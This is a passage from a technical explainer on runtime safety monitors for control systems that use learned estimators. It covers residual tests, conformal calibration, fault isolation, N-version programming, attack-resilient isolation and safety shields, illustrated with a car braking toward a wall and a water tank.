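This lets us compare the rules fairly. In the following table, each rule's threshold allows one false alarm an hour, given ten tests a second, independent Gaussian errors and a spread of 1.12 metres.

| Rule | Average delay for a steady error of 1.12 m | Average delay for a steady error of 3.35 m |
|---|---|---|
| One residual beyond 4.19 spreads | 141 s | 0.9 s |
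| Three in a row beyond 2.16 spreads | 61 s | 0.5 s |
| Cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 9.33 | 1.9 s | 0.4 s |

The cumulative sum is far better than a single test at finding small, lasting errors. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects an error of the chosen size sooner. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the cumulative sum as exactly optimal when engineers judge delay by its worst case. For very large errors, a single test can be quicker. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares a three-sigma test with a cumulative sum that has slightly fewer false alarms. The single test takes 1.02 attempts on average to detect an error of five spreads, while the cumulative sum takes 1.69. Factories often run both for this reason.

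Even in 1.9 seconds, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 19 metres. The cumulative sum can detect that an estimator has degraded, but it is too slow to replace the check that the car can still stop.

All these figures assume that errors are independent from one test to the next. But an estimator's errors usually persist, because glare or a dirty lens lasts for many frames. If successive residuals have a correlation of 0.9, a false alarm has about a 45% chance of being followed by another at the next test. Requiring two alarms in a row then removes roughly half the false alarms, whereas with independent errors it would remove all but one in 370. Correlation also makes false alarms more frequent with cumulative sums. Bourazas gives an example in which the average time to a false alarm falls from 200 tests to 38 when the correlation between successive values is 0.5.

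The usual remedy for correlated residuals is to predict each residual from the previous ones and test only the unexpected part. This restores the false-alarm rate but also removes part of a real fault. If the correlation between successive residuals is 0.5, the prediction removes half of a steady error but only 13% of the random part's standard deviation. A steady error that equaled one standard deviation before the prediction equals only 0.58 of the new, smaller standard deviation.

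### Setting the threshold from past runs

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past runs, so it doesn't need to assume how the errors are distributed. Suppose engineers record 99 approaches to the wall in which the new estimator worked properly. They keep the largest residual from each approach and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 values.

The next healthy approach will also have a largest residual, bringing the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes the new approach from the recorded ones, its largest residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest). It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, so the probability of a false alarm at any time during the approach is 5%.

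The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 approaches is equally likely. Errors that persist within an approach don't violate this assumption, because each approach contributes only one number. With 99 runs, the lowest rate that engineers can guarantee is 1%, and guaranteeing 0.1% would take 999 runs. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that they might have recorded. For nine in ten of those sets, the true rate lies between about 2% and 9%.

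*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this use of each run's maximum simple but conservative. The threshold has to allow for the hardest moment of a run, even during the easy parts. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore lets the threshold vary with time.

A bound on false alarms does not limit missed faults. For example, a threshold of one kilometre would never cause a false alarm, but it would miss every fault. To bound the misses, engineers need runs in which the estimator failed. With 99 such runs, they can record the residual at the moment of each failure and set the threshold at the fifth smallest. By the same ranking argument, the residual of a new fault has a 5% probability of falling below that threshold.

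The two requirements can conflict. If the healthy runs require a threshold of at least 2.8 metres and the faulty runs require one of at most 2.2 metres, no threshold satisfies both. Only a score that separates healthy runs from faulty ones more clearly will help.

Faulty runs are hard to collect, so it matters how many a method needs. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove that their method can limit misses to 5% with more than 19 unsafe examples, and they recommend about 30. A standard statistical bound that holds with 95% confidence would need about 600. Most of their experiments used around 50 unsafe examples, and in many of the experiments false alarms occurred in less than 1% of safe situations. They also show that with only nine examples, any method that relies only on the ranking of scores must have a false-alarm rate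 of at least 50% to limit misses to 5%, which makes the warning useless.

The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. The method bounds the chance of missing any single fault, but misses may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this may satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may be much less reassuring to a company with a large fleet.

Neither bound holds once conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists the usual causes in robotics as changes in the environment or the operator's behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift. Deliberately created faults can also mislead. If all 99 faulty runs involve fog, for example, the bound does not cover a cracked lens. The fallback system can also change the conditions, because the advanced controller brings the car into situations that the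 old controller avoided.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, include this problem in their formula. They bound the probability of missing a fault by

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of faulty calibration runs, and TV measures how much the situations in which faults occur have changed since calibration. TV is the largest change in the probability of any event. With δ at 5%, 99 faulty runs and a TV of 0.3, the bound is 36%. Nobody can calculate TV without knowing the new conditions, so the formula shows how quickly the guarantee weakens but gives no number for a particular road. Sinha and colleagues remove the term by collecting the calibration runs with the fallback system already in control, in the same environment, while a supervisor with access to the true state triggers every fallback.

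Engineers can break exchangeability even when conditions stay the same. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted how long turbofan engines would last, with intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. When they calibrated on whole engines that the model had not trained on, the simplest conformal method's intervals contained it 96% of the time. When they split readings from the same engines between training and calibration, the figure for new engines was only 90%, and 78% in the worst-predicted stage of engine life. The model had already trained on the calibration engines, so its errors on them were too small. For the car, engineers should likewise put all the data from each approach in either training or calibration, not both.

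### Can a learned estimator report its own error?

A single spread for all situations is crude, since the new estimator may be excellent in daylight and poor at night. Many learned estimators therefore report an uncertainty with every estimate. A common method is a deep ensemble, in which several networks train separately from different random starting points and each outputs an estimate and a variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their estimates. If five networks give 21, 22, 22, 22 and 23 metres, each with a variance of 0.25, the total variance is 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65, and the spread is its square root, 0.81 metres.

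Putting the new estimator's reported uncertainty straight into the residual test is risky. If the estimator is failing and reports a spread of 5 metres, the expected spread of the residual rises to 5.1 metres and the threshold to 15.3 metres, so a disagreement of 9 metres passes as normal. A safer design bases the threshold on the spread measured in healthy operation and treats a high reported uncertainty as a separate reason for alarm.

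The reported uncertainty can also be much too small. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, first under familiar conditions and then under conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as higher ship speeds or a new type of engine fault. Eleven of the methods always gave an interval. Under familiar conditions, the intervals from the conformal methods in this group contained the true value about 95% of the time on every dataset, but under the harshest conditions, the average rates for all eleven methods fell to between 40% and 75%.

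The deep ensemble achieved 60%, but its intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect ordering). Its uncertainty was more useful for ranking situations by likely error than for estimating the error in metres. New calibration data from the harsh conditions could correct the scale of the intervals, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a correction learned under familiar conditions would carry over.

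One dataset came from a roadside air-quality sensor. The models were trained on data up to the end of November and tested through the winter. On held-out data from the earlier period, the four methods tracked month by month covered 93–97% of true values. From December to March, the ensemble covered only 77–84%, a drop that validation on the earlier months did not reveal.

The twelfth method can decline to answer when too few calibration points resemble the new input. It declined 85% of the time under the harshest conditions. That rate would make it nearly useless in most engineering work, but a fallback system can use its trusted controller whenever the method declines. The method can still be wrong when it does answer. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, it answered only 3% of the time, and just 67% of the intervals it gave contained the true value.

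Out-of-distribution scores instead measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data. One popular score applies the chi-squared formula to a network's internal features instead of to residuals. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such scores detect unusual features or an uncertain choice of label, and that neither is the same as an unfamiliar input. A network can learn to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they showed such a network pictures of dogs, the feature-based score ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They argue that ensembles do not solve the problem either. Their experiments used image classifiers, so the effect may differ in size for distance estimators, but a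 distance estimator also learns only the features that its training rewards.

A fallback needs to detect estimator errors, and even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would not achieve this, because an estimator can be accurate on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one. Tests against actual failures are more relevant. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) compares several uncertainty scores on nine simulated robot-arm tasks, with alarm thresholds calibrated on 20 runs per task. The best score classified 79.4% of runs correctly, with an average detection time of 47% of the maximum run length. This is clearly better than chance, but far too unreliable and too late to be the only protection for a moving car.

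Conformal calibration can turn even a poor score into an alarm with a bounded miss rate, but that alarm will often go off when nothing is wrong.

### Three definitions of a material disagreement

A disagreement could count if it is statistically surprising, if it leads to very different commands, or if it could change whether the baseline can still keep the plant safe.

Statistical surprise is the easiest to measure, since it needs no model of what the plant will do next. But it doesn't reflect how much a disagreement matters. The same 6-metre disagreement was acceptable at one distance from the wall and required a fallback at another. More precise estimators can make this problem worse. If both estimators had a spread of 1 centimetre, the three-sigma threshold would be about 4 centimetres, and the car would fall back over differences too small to affect any braking decision.

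Comparing commands accounts for what the machine will do, but it fails near switching points. The baseline brakes fully at a reading of 13.0 metres and lightly at 13.1, so readings only 10 centimetres apart can produce very different braking. A small difference in commands can also be dangerous. If the advanced controller brakes at 4.5 m/s² where the baseline would brake at 5, the car needs 11.1 metres to stop instead of 10, and it hits the wall if only 10.5 metres are available.

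For safety, recoverability is the best of the three definitions because it concerns the outcome that the fallback exists to prevent. But it is only as reliable as the switching rule's assumptions, and it gives no early warning. On an open road, for example, the new estimate could be 30 metres too high without affecting recoverability. It also ignores damage that the safety rules don't cover. A chemical process can remain recoverable while it spoils a batch.

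When the recoverable set is too complicated to compute, engineers can train a network to approximate it, but this again introduces unknown errors. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five networks to predict how much safety margin a learned backup controller could maintain. They subtracted a correction for overconfidence, calculated by conformal calibration, and switched to the backup whenever the corrected margin for the next state was zero or less. In a simulated highway overtaking task, the ordinary controller hit another vehicle or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With the individual networks and their backups, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%.

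More cautious thresholds did not always reduce failures. The network with the largest correction, and so the most cautious switching, failed in 22% of trials. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early switching put the backup controllers in situations they had rarely encountered in training, though they note that 50 trials is a small sample. An ensemble of all five networks failed in 4% of trials, close to the best single network. A lower disagreement threshold is therefore safer only if the backup controller works in the additional situations it has to handle.

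Sinha and colleagues combine the statistical definition with the one based on consequences. They choose the largest estimation error the controller must tolerate, then calibrate an alarm to detect anything larger. Suppose the car needs 15 metres to continue safely at constant speed until the next decision. If its controller allows for errors of up to 2 metres, the car may continue only when the new estimate is at least 17 metres, and the alarm has to catch every larger overestimate. Allowing for 4 metres would cause fewer fallbacks, but the car would have to start braking 2 metres earlier on every approach, even when the new estimate is right.

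## Which of the two is wrong?

A residual shows that two estimates differ, but not which one is wrong. If the old estimate of the distance to the wall is 13 metres and the new one is 22, the new one may be far too high, the old one may be too low by more than its error bound allows, or both may be wrong. Engineers call noticing a fault "detection" and working out which component has it "isolation" or "identification".

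Some systems don't need to find out which of two programs is wrong, because the same response is safe either way. Knight and Leveson (1986) describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310 airliner, two programs on separate processors control the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system disconnects after a delay, and the aircraft can still land safely using backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, signals turn red when two programs disagree.

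The car's switching rule doesn't have to identify which estimate is wrong either, as long as the old estimate's error bound holds. But if the old estimate is wrong, falling back hands the car to the controller that relies on it.

### Breaking the tie

The simplest way to tell which estimate is wrong is to add a third estimate of the same distance. If a radar gives 13.5 metres and only one of the three estimates is wrong, it is the new estimate of 22 metres.

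Satellite navigation shows how many measurements this takes when there are more unknowns. A receiver measures its distance to several satellites and solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. Four measurements are just enough to calculate a position, so they fit together even if one is wrong. With a fifth, the receiver can detect a fault by checking whether all five fit a single position.

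To isolate the fault, the receiver can leave out one measurement at a time and check whether the others fit. This fails with five satellites because any four measurements fit. With six, the remaining five fit if the faulty measurement is left out, and usually don't fit otherwise. Aircraft receivers use this method, known as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. In general, a problem with n unknowns takes n + 1 measurements to detect a single fault and n + 2 to isolate it. The distance to the wall is one unknown, so the car needs two estimates to detect a fault and three to isolate it.

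A model of how the plant moves can sometimes replace the extra sensor. At 10 m/s, the car gets one metre closer to the wall every tenth of a second. If the old estimate falls from 14 metres to 13 in that time while the new one jumps from 15 to 22, only the old estimate's change matches the car's motion. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives other examples from driverless cars. A map may show that a satellite position lies in water, and a series of acceleration readings may exceed what the brakes could produce. Such checks catch sudden jumps more easily than slow drifts, which can look like ordinary motion.

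The system can also take a test action. Suppose the wall is 13 metres away and the new estimator overstates every distance by 69%. When the car moves one metre towards the wall, the old estimate falls by 1 metre and the new one by 1.7. The system can tell which change is right by counting wheel turns. But if the new estimator instead adds 9 metres to every distance, both estimates fall by 1 metre, and the test can't show which estimator is wrong.

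A test action has to be safe whichever estimate is right. If the old estimate is 13 metres, the car has to start braking immediately. It still moves forward while braking, so it can compare the estimates during the fallback.

### Using each source's record

Past error rates show which source is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the new estimator is wrong in 1% of steps and the old one in 0.1%, their errors are independent, and they disagree whenever at least one is wrong. There are three kinds of disagreement:

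- Only the new estimator is wrong in 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.999% of steps.
- Only the old estimator is wrong in 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.099% of steps.
- Both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001% of steps.

Disagreements therefore occur in 1.099% of steps, and in about 91% of those steps (0.999/1.099), only the new estimator is wrong. If fog raises the old estimator's error rate to 5% and leaves the new one's unchanged, this share falls to about 16%. If the fog also raises the new estimator's rate to 20%, the share is 79%.

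| Conditions | New estimator wrong | Old estimator wrong | Disagreements caused by the new one alone | Disagreements caused by the old one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| Fog that affects only the old estimator | 1% | 5% | 16% | 83% |
| Fog that affects both | 20% | 5% | 79% | 17% |

An error rate averaged over all weather would hide these differences, so engineers need a separate rate for each condition. A rise in the frequency of disagreements also suggests that the clear-weather odds no longer apply. The estimators disagree on 1.1% of steps in clear weather and on 6% when fog affects only the old estimator.

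The 16% figure means that the old estimator's error bound, which the switching rule depends on, has probably failed. The new estimator still has no error bound, so the figure doesn't make it safe to rely on.

### Diagnostic graphs

Many components in a driverless car can check one another, so engineers need a systematic way to combine the results. One method comes from research by Preparata, Metze and Chien on computers whose processors test each other. They assumed that tests by a working processor are always correct, while tests by a faulty one may be right or wrong.

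Suppose five processors form a ring in which each tests the next. If exactly one is faulty, the test results identify it. But if processors 1 and 2 are both faulty, the results can be the same as if only processor 1 were faulty. To guarantee identifying up to t faults, a system needs at least 2t + 1 processors, each tested by at least t others. Five processors are therefore enough for two faults, but each would have to be tested by at least two others instead of one.

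Antonante, Spivak and Carlone adapted this method to driverless cars, whose components produce different kinds of output. Their diagnostic graph represents each component as a point and each consistency test as a line between two points. In their example, 11 components work out the car's position, and the tests are guaranteed to identify a faulty component only if no other component is faulty at the same time.

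For the components that update most often, adding tests between successive moments raised this limit from one fault to three. But each component is counted separately at each moment in the graph, so one that stays faulty for all three moments counts as three faults. The higher limit therefore covers only one lasting fault.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents ways to find the most plausible explanation for a set of test results. Suppose the radar and lidar (which measures distance with a laser) agree on the obstacles, but the camera's list conflicts with theirs. A camera fault alone would explain this. If the camera is right, the radar and lidar must both be wrong in the same way. One of the paper's algorithms therefore looks for the smallest set of faults that fits the results.

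Another algorithm allows for unreliable tests. It estimates from past data how often each test catches a fault and how often it raises a false alarm, then looks for the most probable set of faults. For example, suppose a test catches 90% of camera faults and raises a false alarm about a healthy radar 2% of the time. If the camera is faulty and the radar is healthy, the test raises no alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or 9.8%.

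The researchers tried these algorithms on Apollo, Baidu's driverless-car software, in a driving simulator. Every 0.3 seconds, 18 tests compared the obstacles reported by the radar, the lidar, the camera and the software that combines all three. The scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck and an overturned truck blocking the lane.

| Method | Accuracy at identifying faults | Accuracy at detecting that a fault exists |
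|---|---|---|
| Most probable set of faults | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame both sources | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic algorithm was best at identification, but a fixed ranking of the sources by reliability did almost as well. The gap was less than one percentage point on only 165 test samples, some of which may have come from within 0.3 seconds of a training sample, so it is weak evidence for the more complicated method. But the ranking would be misleading in conditions that changed which source was more reliable, as the fog does in the earlier example.

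The probabilistic algorithm did worst at detection because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A fallback system could therefore revert to the trusted controller as soon as any test fails, then use the probabilistic algorithm to look for the cause.

The number of simultaneous faults the system is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliably the tests detect them. If each test fails whenever any fault it covers is present, the system can identify up to five simultaneous faults using Apollo's graph. If a test may pass when all the faults it covers occur together, the number falls to three. If a test may pass whenever a fault is present, there is no guarantee.

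In another simulated scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the alarm went off 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and both the camera and the lidar missed it. Because the sensors no longer disagreed, the alarm stopped, although the deer was still ahead. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

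### Errors that both sources share

A common-mode error makes both sources wrong while they still agree. Even a small overlap in the causes of their errors makes this much more frequent. At the clear-weather rates above, two independent estimators are both wrong in 1 step in 100,000. If half of the old estimator's errors instead come from a dirty lens that it shares with the new one, and the dirt shifts both estimates equally, both are wrong in 1 step in 2,000, even though each estimator's own error rate is unchanged. Comparing the two estimates cannot detect these shared errors.

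Designers can try to avoid shared errors by developing the two sources separately. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Reliability calculations for these systems often assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program, which had already undergone several million tests.

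Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. They actually did so in 1,255 cases, and in two of these, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the two comparisons give different answers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

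Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million, while a majority of three programs failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed in only about 1 case per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students disputed the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had not followed a rigorous development process, that the problem was too small to produce much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In one of their own experiments, with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

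In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so it left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's specification did.

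They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics. It also found that the programs did not fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on the experiment, explains that duplicate hardware can be highly reliable because parts wear out independently, but that the same conclusion does not automatically apply to design faults in software.

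Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, because both experiments that tested independence rejected it. But they said that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful if engineers allowed for shared failures.

Critical systems in airliners are usually allowed no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at that level of reliability.

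The question is topical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). But versions written by the same model may also share errors that come from its training data.

Learned estimators have a similar problem. Antonante and colleagues note that two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, in which case comparing them will not reveal the error. The problem is most extreme when the old estimator produced the new one's training labels. The new estimator then learns to reproduce the old one's errors, so agreement between them shows mainly that the training worked.

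Shared errors also weaken the evidence from a third source. In the fog that affects only the old estimator, only the new one is wrong in 16% of disagreements. Suppose a third source that is wrong in 2% of steps agrees with the old estimate. If its errors are independent, the probability that only the new estimator is wrong rises to about 90%, even if we cautiously assume that the third source always repeats the old estimator's error when both are wrong. But if, in addition to its independent errors, it repeats half of the old estimator's errors, the probability rises to only 27%, so the majority is probably wrong.

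### Judging a controller by what the plant does

The 1995 Simplex report describes an optional diagnostic, the correlation between the old and new controllers' outputs. The cart that must stay within 1 metre of its target shows how this could work. If the cart is at rest 0.9 metres to the right of the target, its baseline controller commands −0.9 m/s². A more aggressive controller might command −1.8, but a command of +0.5 would push the cart further away and suggest a fault. One centimetre from the target, commands of −0.01 and +0.02 could both be reasonable. Engineers should therefore measure the correlation separately at different distances and use it only where it is strong.

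This check assumes the old controller is right. It also fails if both controllers use the same faulty position sensor, because they may then push hard in the same wrong direction.

The report's main method is model-based voting, in which computers monitor the plant and can replace their leader. According to Sha and colleagues, a group of three computers can tolerate any number of design errors in the complex controller's software, and even sabotage confined to one computer. Once the group has removed a faulty leader, the two remaining computers can still detect a conflict, but neither can outvote the other.

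Model-based voting may detect a faulty estimator too late, because it relies on the plant's behaviour to reveal the error. A car that overestimates its distance to the wall by 9 metres drives normally until it should have braked. The monitoring computers therefore need the switching rule's check that the car can still stop, using a distance estimate from another source.

### Deliberately caused disagreement

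The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental. But an attacker might provoke a disagreement to force the system into its weaker baseline mode, or keep an error small enough to avoid an alarm.

One defence is to use sensors that work on different physical principles, so that interference with one doesn't cause a matching error in the others. For example, a satellite receiver's consistency check can't detect false signals that all fit the same wrong position. Wheel sensors and accelerometers don't use those signals, so they can still show that the car didn't move the way the receiver reports.

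Engineers can also limit how large a hidden error can be. The cumulative-sum test from the previous section adds up residuals, so it limits their average. If the test has raised no alarm, the average residual over the last n tests is at most

(k + h/n) × σ.

With the earlier settings of k = 0.5, h = 9.33 and σ = 1.12 metres, the average residual over 100 tests, or ten seconds, cannot exceed 0.66 metres without raising an alarm. A test of single residuals with the same false-alarm rate would never detect a constant residual just under 4.7 metres. But the cumulative sum can miss one brief residual of up to 11 metres, and the single-residual test would catch a large one, such as one of 10 metres, so it is safer to run both.

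These limits apply to the difference between the estimates. They limit the new estimator's error only if the old estimate is trustworthy, which is another reason to isolate it from the attacker.

Small errors can also build up. If the car calculates its position from its speed, an undetected speed error of 0.1 m/s becomes a position error of 6 metres after a minute. The car therefore needs an independent position measurement before the drift could exceed its safety margin.

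Isolation protects the trusted controller from the untrusted software. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, demonstrated this on a small quadcopter. They ran the advanced controller in a container, a restricted software environment with no direct access to the sensors or motors, and a simpler safety controller outside it on the same computer. The system limited the container's use of the processor, memory and communication channel. A monitor switched to the safety controller if the advanced controller's commands stopped arriving or the drone's tilt differed too much from the intended tilt.

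The system was then tested in flight against attempts to overload it. In one flight without the memory limit, the drone crashed even though the trusted controller was flying it from outside the container, which held only the program causing the overload. A correct backup therefore also needed protection for the resources it used. With the limit in place, the drone wobbled and then steadied. When the overload affected the communication channel, the drone flew in widening circles until the monitor switched to the safety controller, which stabilised it. When the advanced controller shut down in another flight, the monitor noticed that commands had stopped and successfully switched to the safety controller.

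These flights are useful demonstrations, but they cover only overload attacks. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker could not escape the container. Their design requires a verified operating system outside the container, but the prototype used ordinary Linux.

The switches that saved the drone also left it without the advanced controller, which may be what an attacker wants. A drone in a laboratory can acceptably hold its position until someone lands it, but a baseline that always brakes to a stop could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Engineers therefore need a baseline whose response is acceptable wherever an attacker might trigger it.

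## Can unsafe commands be corrected without handing over all control?

The Simplex rule gives all control to the trusted controller, even if only one of the advanced controller's commands was dangerous. Shields and safety filters leave the advanced controller in charge and change only the commands that could endanger the plant.

### Building a shield

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could break a formal safety rule. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed generating shields automatically for hardware designs too complex to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

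One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The engineer first writes these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "always" and X means "one second later":

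G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Under the third part, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the next two seconds. The fourth part is the same rule for opening.

The engineer then supplies an abstract model of the tank. It leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater and the energy bill. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank can therefore gain up to 2 litres per second with the valve open, and lose up to 1 litre per second with it closed.

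Software combines the rule and the model into a game between two players. The environment chooses how much water flows, the system chooses the valve setting, and the system wins if it never breaks the rule. To find the states from which the system can always win, the software starts with every state that satisfies the rule and removes those in which every available action might lead to a removed state. It repeats this until nothing changes. In whole litres, the reasoning near the bottom of the tank goes like this:

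- At level 0, the system has already lost.
- At level 1, it loses if the valve has to stay closed for one more second, because the last litre may drain away.
- At level 2, it loses if the valve has to stay closed for two more seconds.
- At level 3 with the valve open, the system can still win by keeping it open. Closing it would mean three closed seconds, which could drain all 3 litres.

The shield therefore blocks "close" at level 3 and allows it at level 4. Opening the valve keeps it open for three seconds and can add up to 6 litres, so the shield blocks "open" above level 93. The full game has 602 states, and the software produced the shield in less than a second.

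The winning states resemble the recoverable set, but their definition doesn't depend on a particular baseline controller. A state is winning if some sequence of actions keeps the tank safe, whatever the water does.

### Offering a list or replacing a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. In the first, the shield gives the learned controller a list of safe actions at every step, and the controller picks one. At level 3 with the valve open, the list contains only "keep open". The controller must be able to choose from a changing list.

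In the second arrangement, the controller can select any action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works even if the controller can't be modified, so it suits an advanced controller bought from a supplier. The controller can also rank several actions, and the shield then uses the highest-ranked safe one.

Either way, the tank stays within the rule by the same kind of induction that supports the Simplex theorem. Every winning state has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another winning state. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if taking it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

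The proof does not cover environments that the model excludes. If water leaks out at 2 litres per second, the tank can run dry even with a perfect shield. The game counts environment behaviour outside the model as a win for the system, so the shield need not restrict anything afterwards. A wrong level reading can also let the tank run dry. If the true level is 3 and the estimator gives 5, the shield allows "close", and the tank may be empty three seconds later.

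In four simulated tasks, including the tank, a car driving round a block and a submarine video game, the shielded learners scored at least as well as the unshielded ones. The tank controllers also learned much faster with a shield. These results are encouraging, but the simulated environments were simple and the engineers had accurate models of them.

A shield that replaces an unsafe command may not be able to determine which safe command the controller should have given. Bloem and colleagues give the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never be green at the same time, and both must be red for a moment before the green light moves from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller turns the highway light green too. The shield can either keep only the farm road's light green or turn both lights red. Because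 it cannot determine which is correct, it tracks both possibilities and uses the controller's later outputs to narrow them down.

The shield may deviate from the controller for at most k steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's outputs. For the traffic lights, the software found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second, and that shield needed only 41 logic gates. More complicated rules can take much longer, because in the worst case each additional state in the combined rules roughly quadruples the computing time.

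### When corrections come too often

A shield hands control back as soon as the next proposed action is safe. With a physical plant, this can make oscillations grow even if both controllers are good, because control may switch back and forth at the wrong moments.

Kloos and Majumdar (2013), in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, describe a system in which either controller, used alone, makes oscillations die away. The old controller also obeys a safety rule that the new one sometimes breaks. A supervisor that switched to the old controller only when the rule required it used the new one 75% of the time. The system obeyed the rule, but its oscillations grew without limit.

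The remedy is to limit how often the supervisor switches. In this example, an energy-like measure of the oscillation can double at each switch. Between switches it shrinks at 2% per second, so it takes about 35 seconds (50 × ln 2) to halve. If switches are more than 35 seconds apart on average, the decay outweighs the jumps and the system settles.

The supervisor can enforce this by counting steps. It acts every 0.785 seconds, so it needs an average of 45 steps between switches. Each fallback and return involves two switches, so the full cycle should take at least 90 steps. The new controller might run for only one step before the next fallback, so the simplest strategy runs the old one for 89 steps after each fallback. An adaptive version also counts the steps the new controller ran and shortens the wait accordingly.

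The adaptive version kept the system safe and stable, but the new controller ran only 6.3% of the time, about 80% of the maximum possible for any strategy with the same average interval between switches. In a simulated bicycle, oscillations died away so quickly that switches needed to be only 0.027 seconds apart on average. In four tests with repeated disturbances, the new controller ran 71–82% of the time, which was over 99% of the time it was safe to use. How much the new controller can run without causing instability therefore depends mainly on how quickly the plant settles compared with how often something disturbs it.

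The method assumes that the new controller is stable by itself. A controller that acts on a failing estimator may be unstable, and then no waiting time derived this way is enough.

### Shields for continuous states and commands

The tank has a few hundred states, but a car's distance and speed can take any value. One solution is to divide the states into a grid of small cells and play the game on those cells. An action is safe in a cell if every cell it could lead to is safe.

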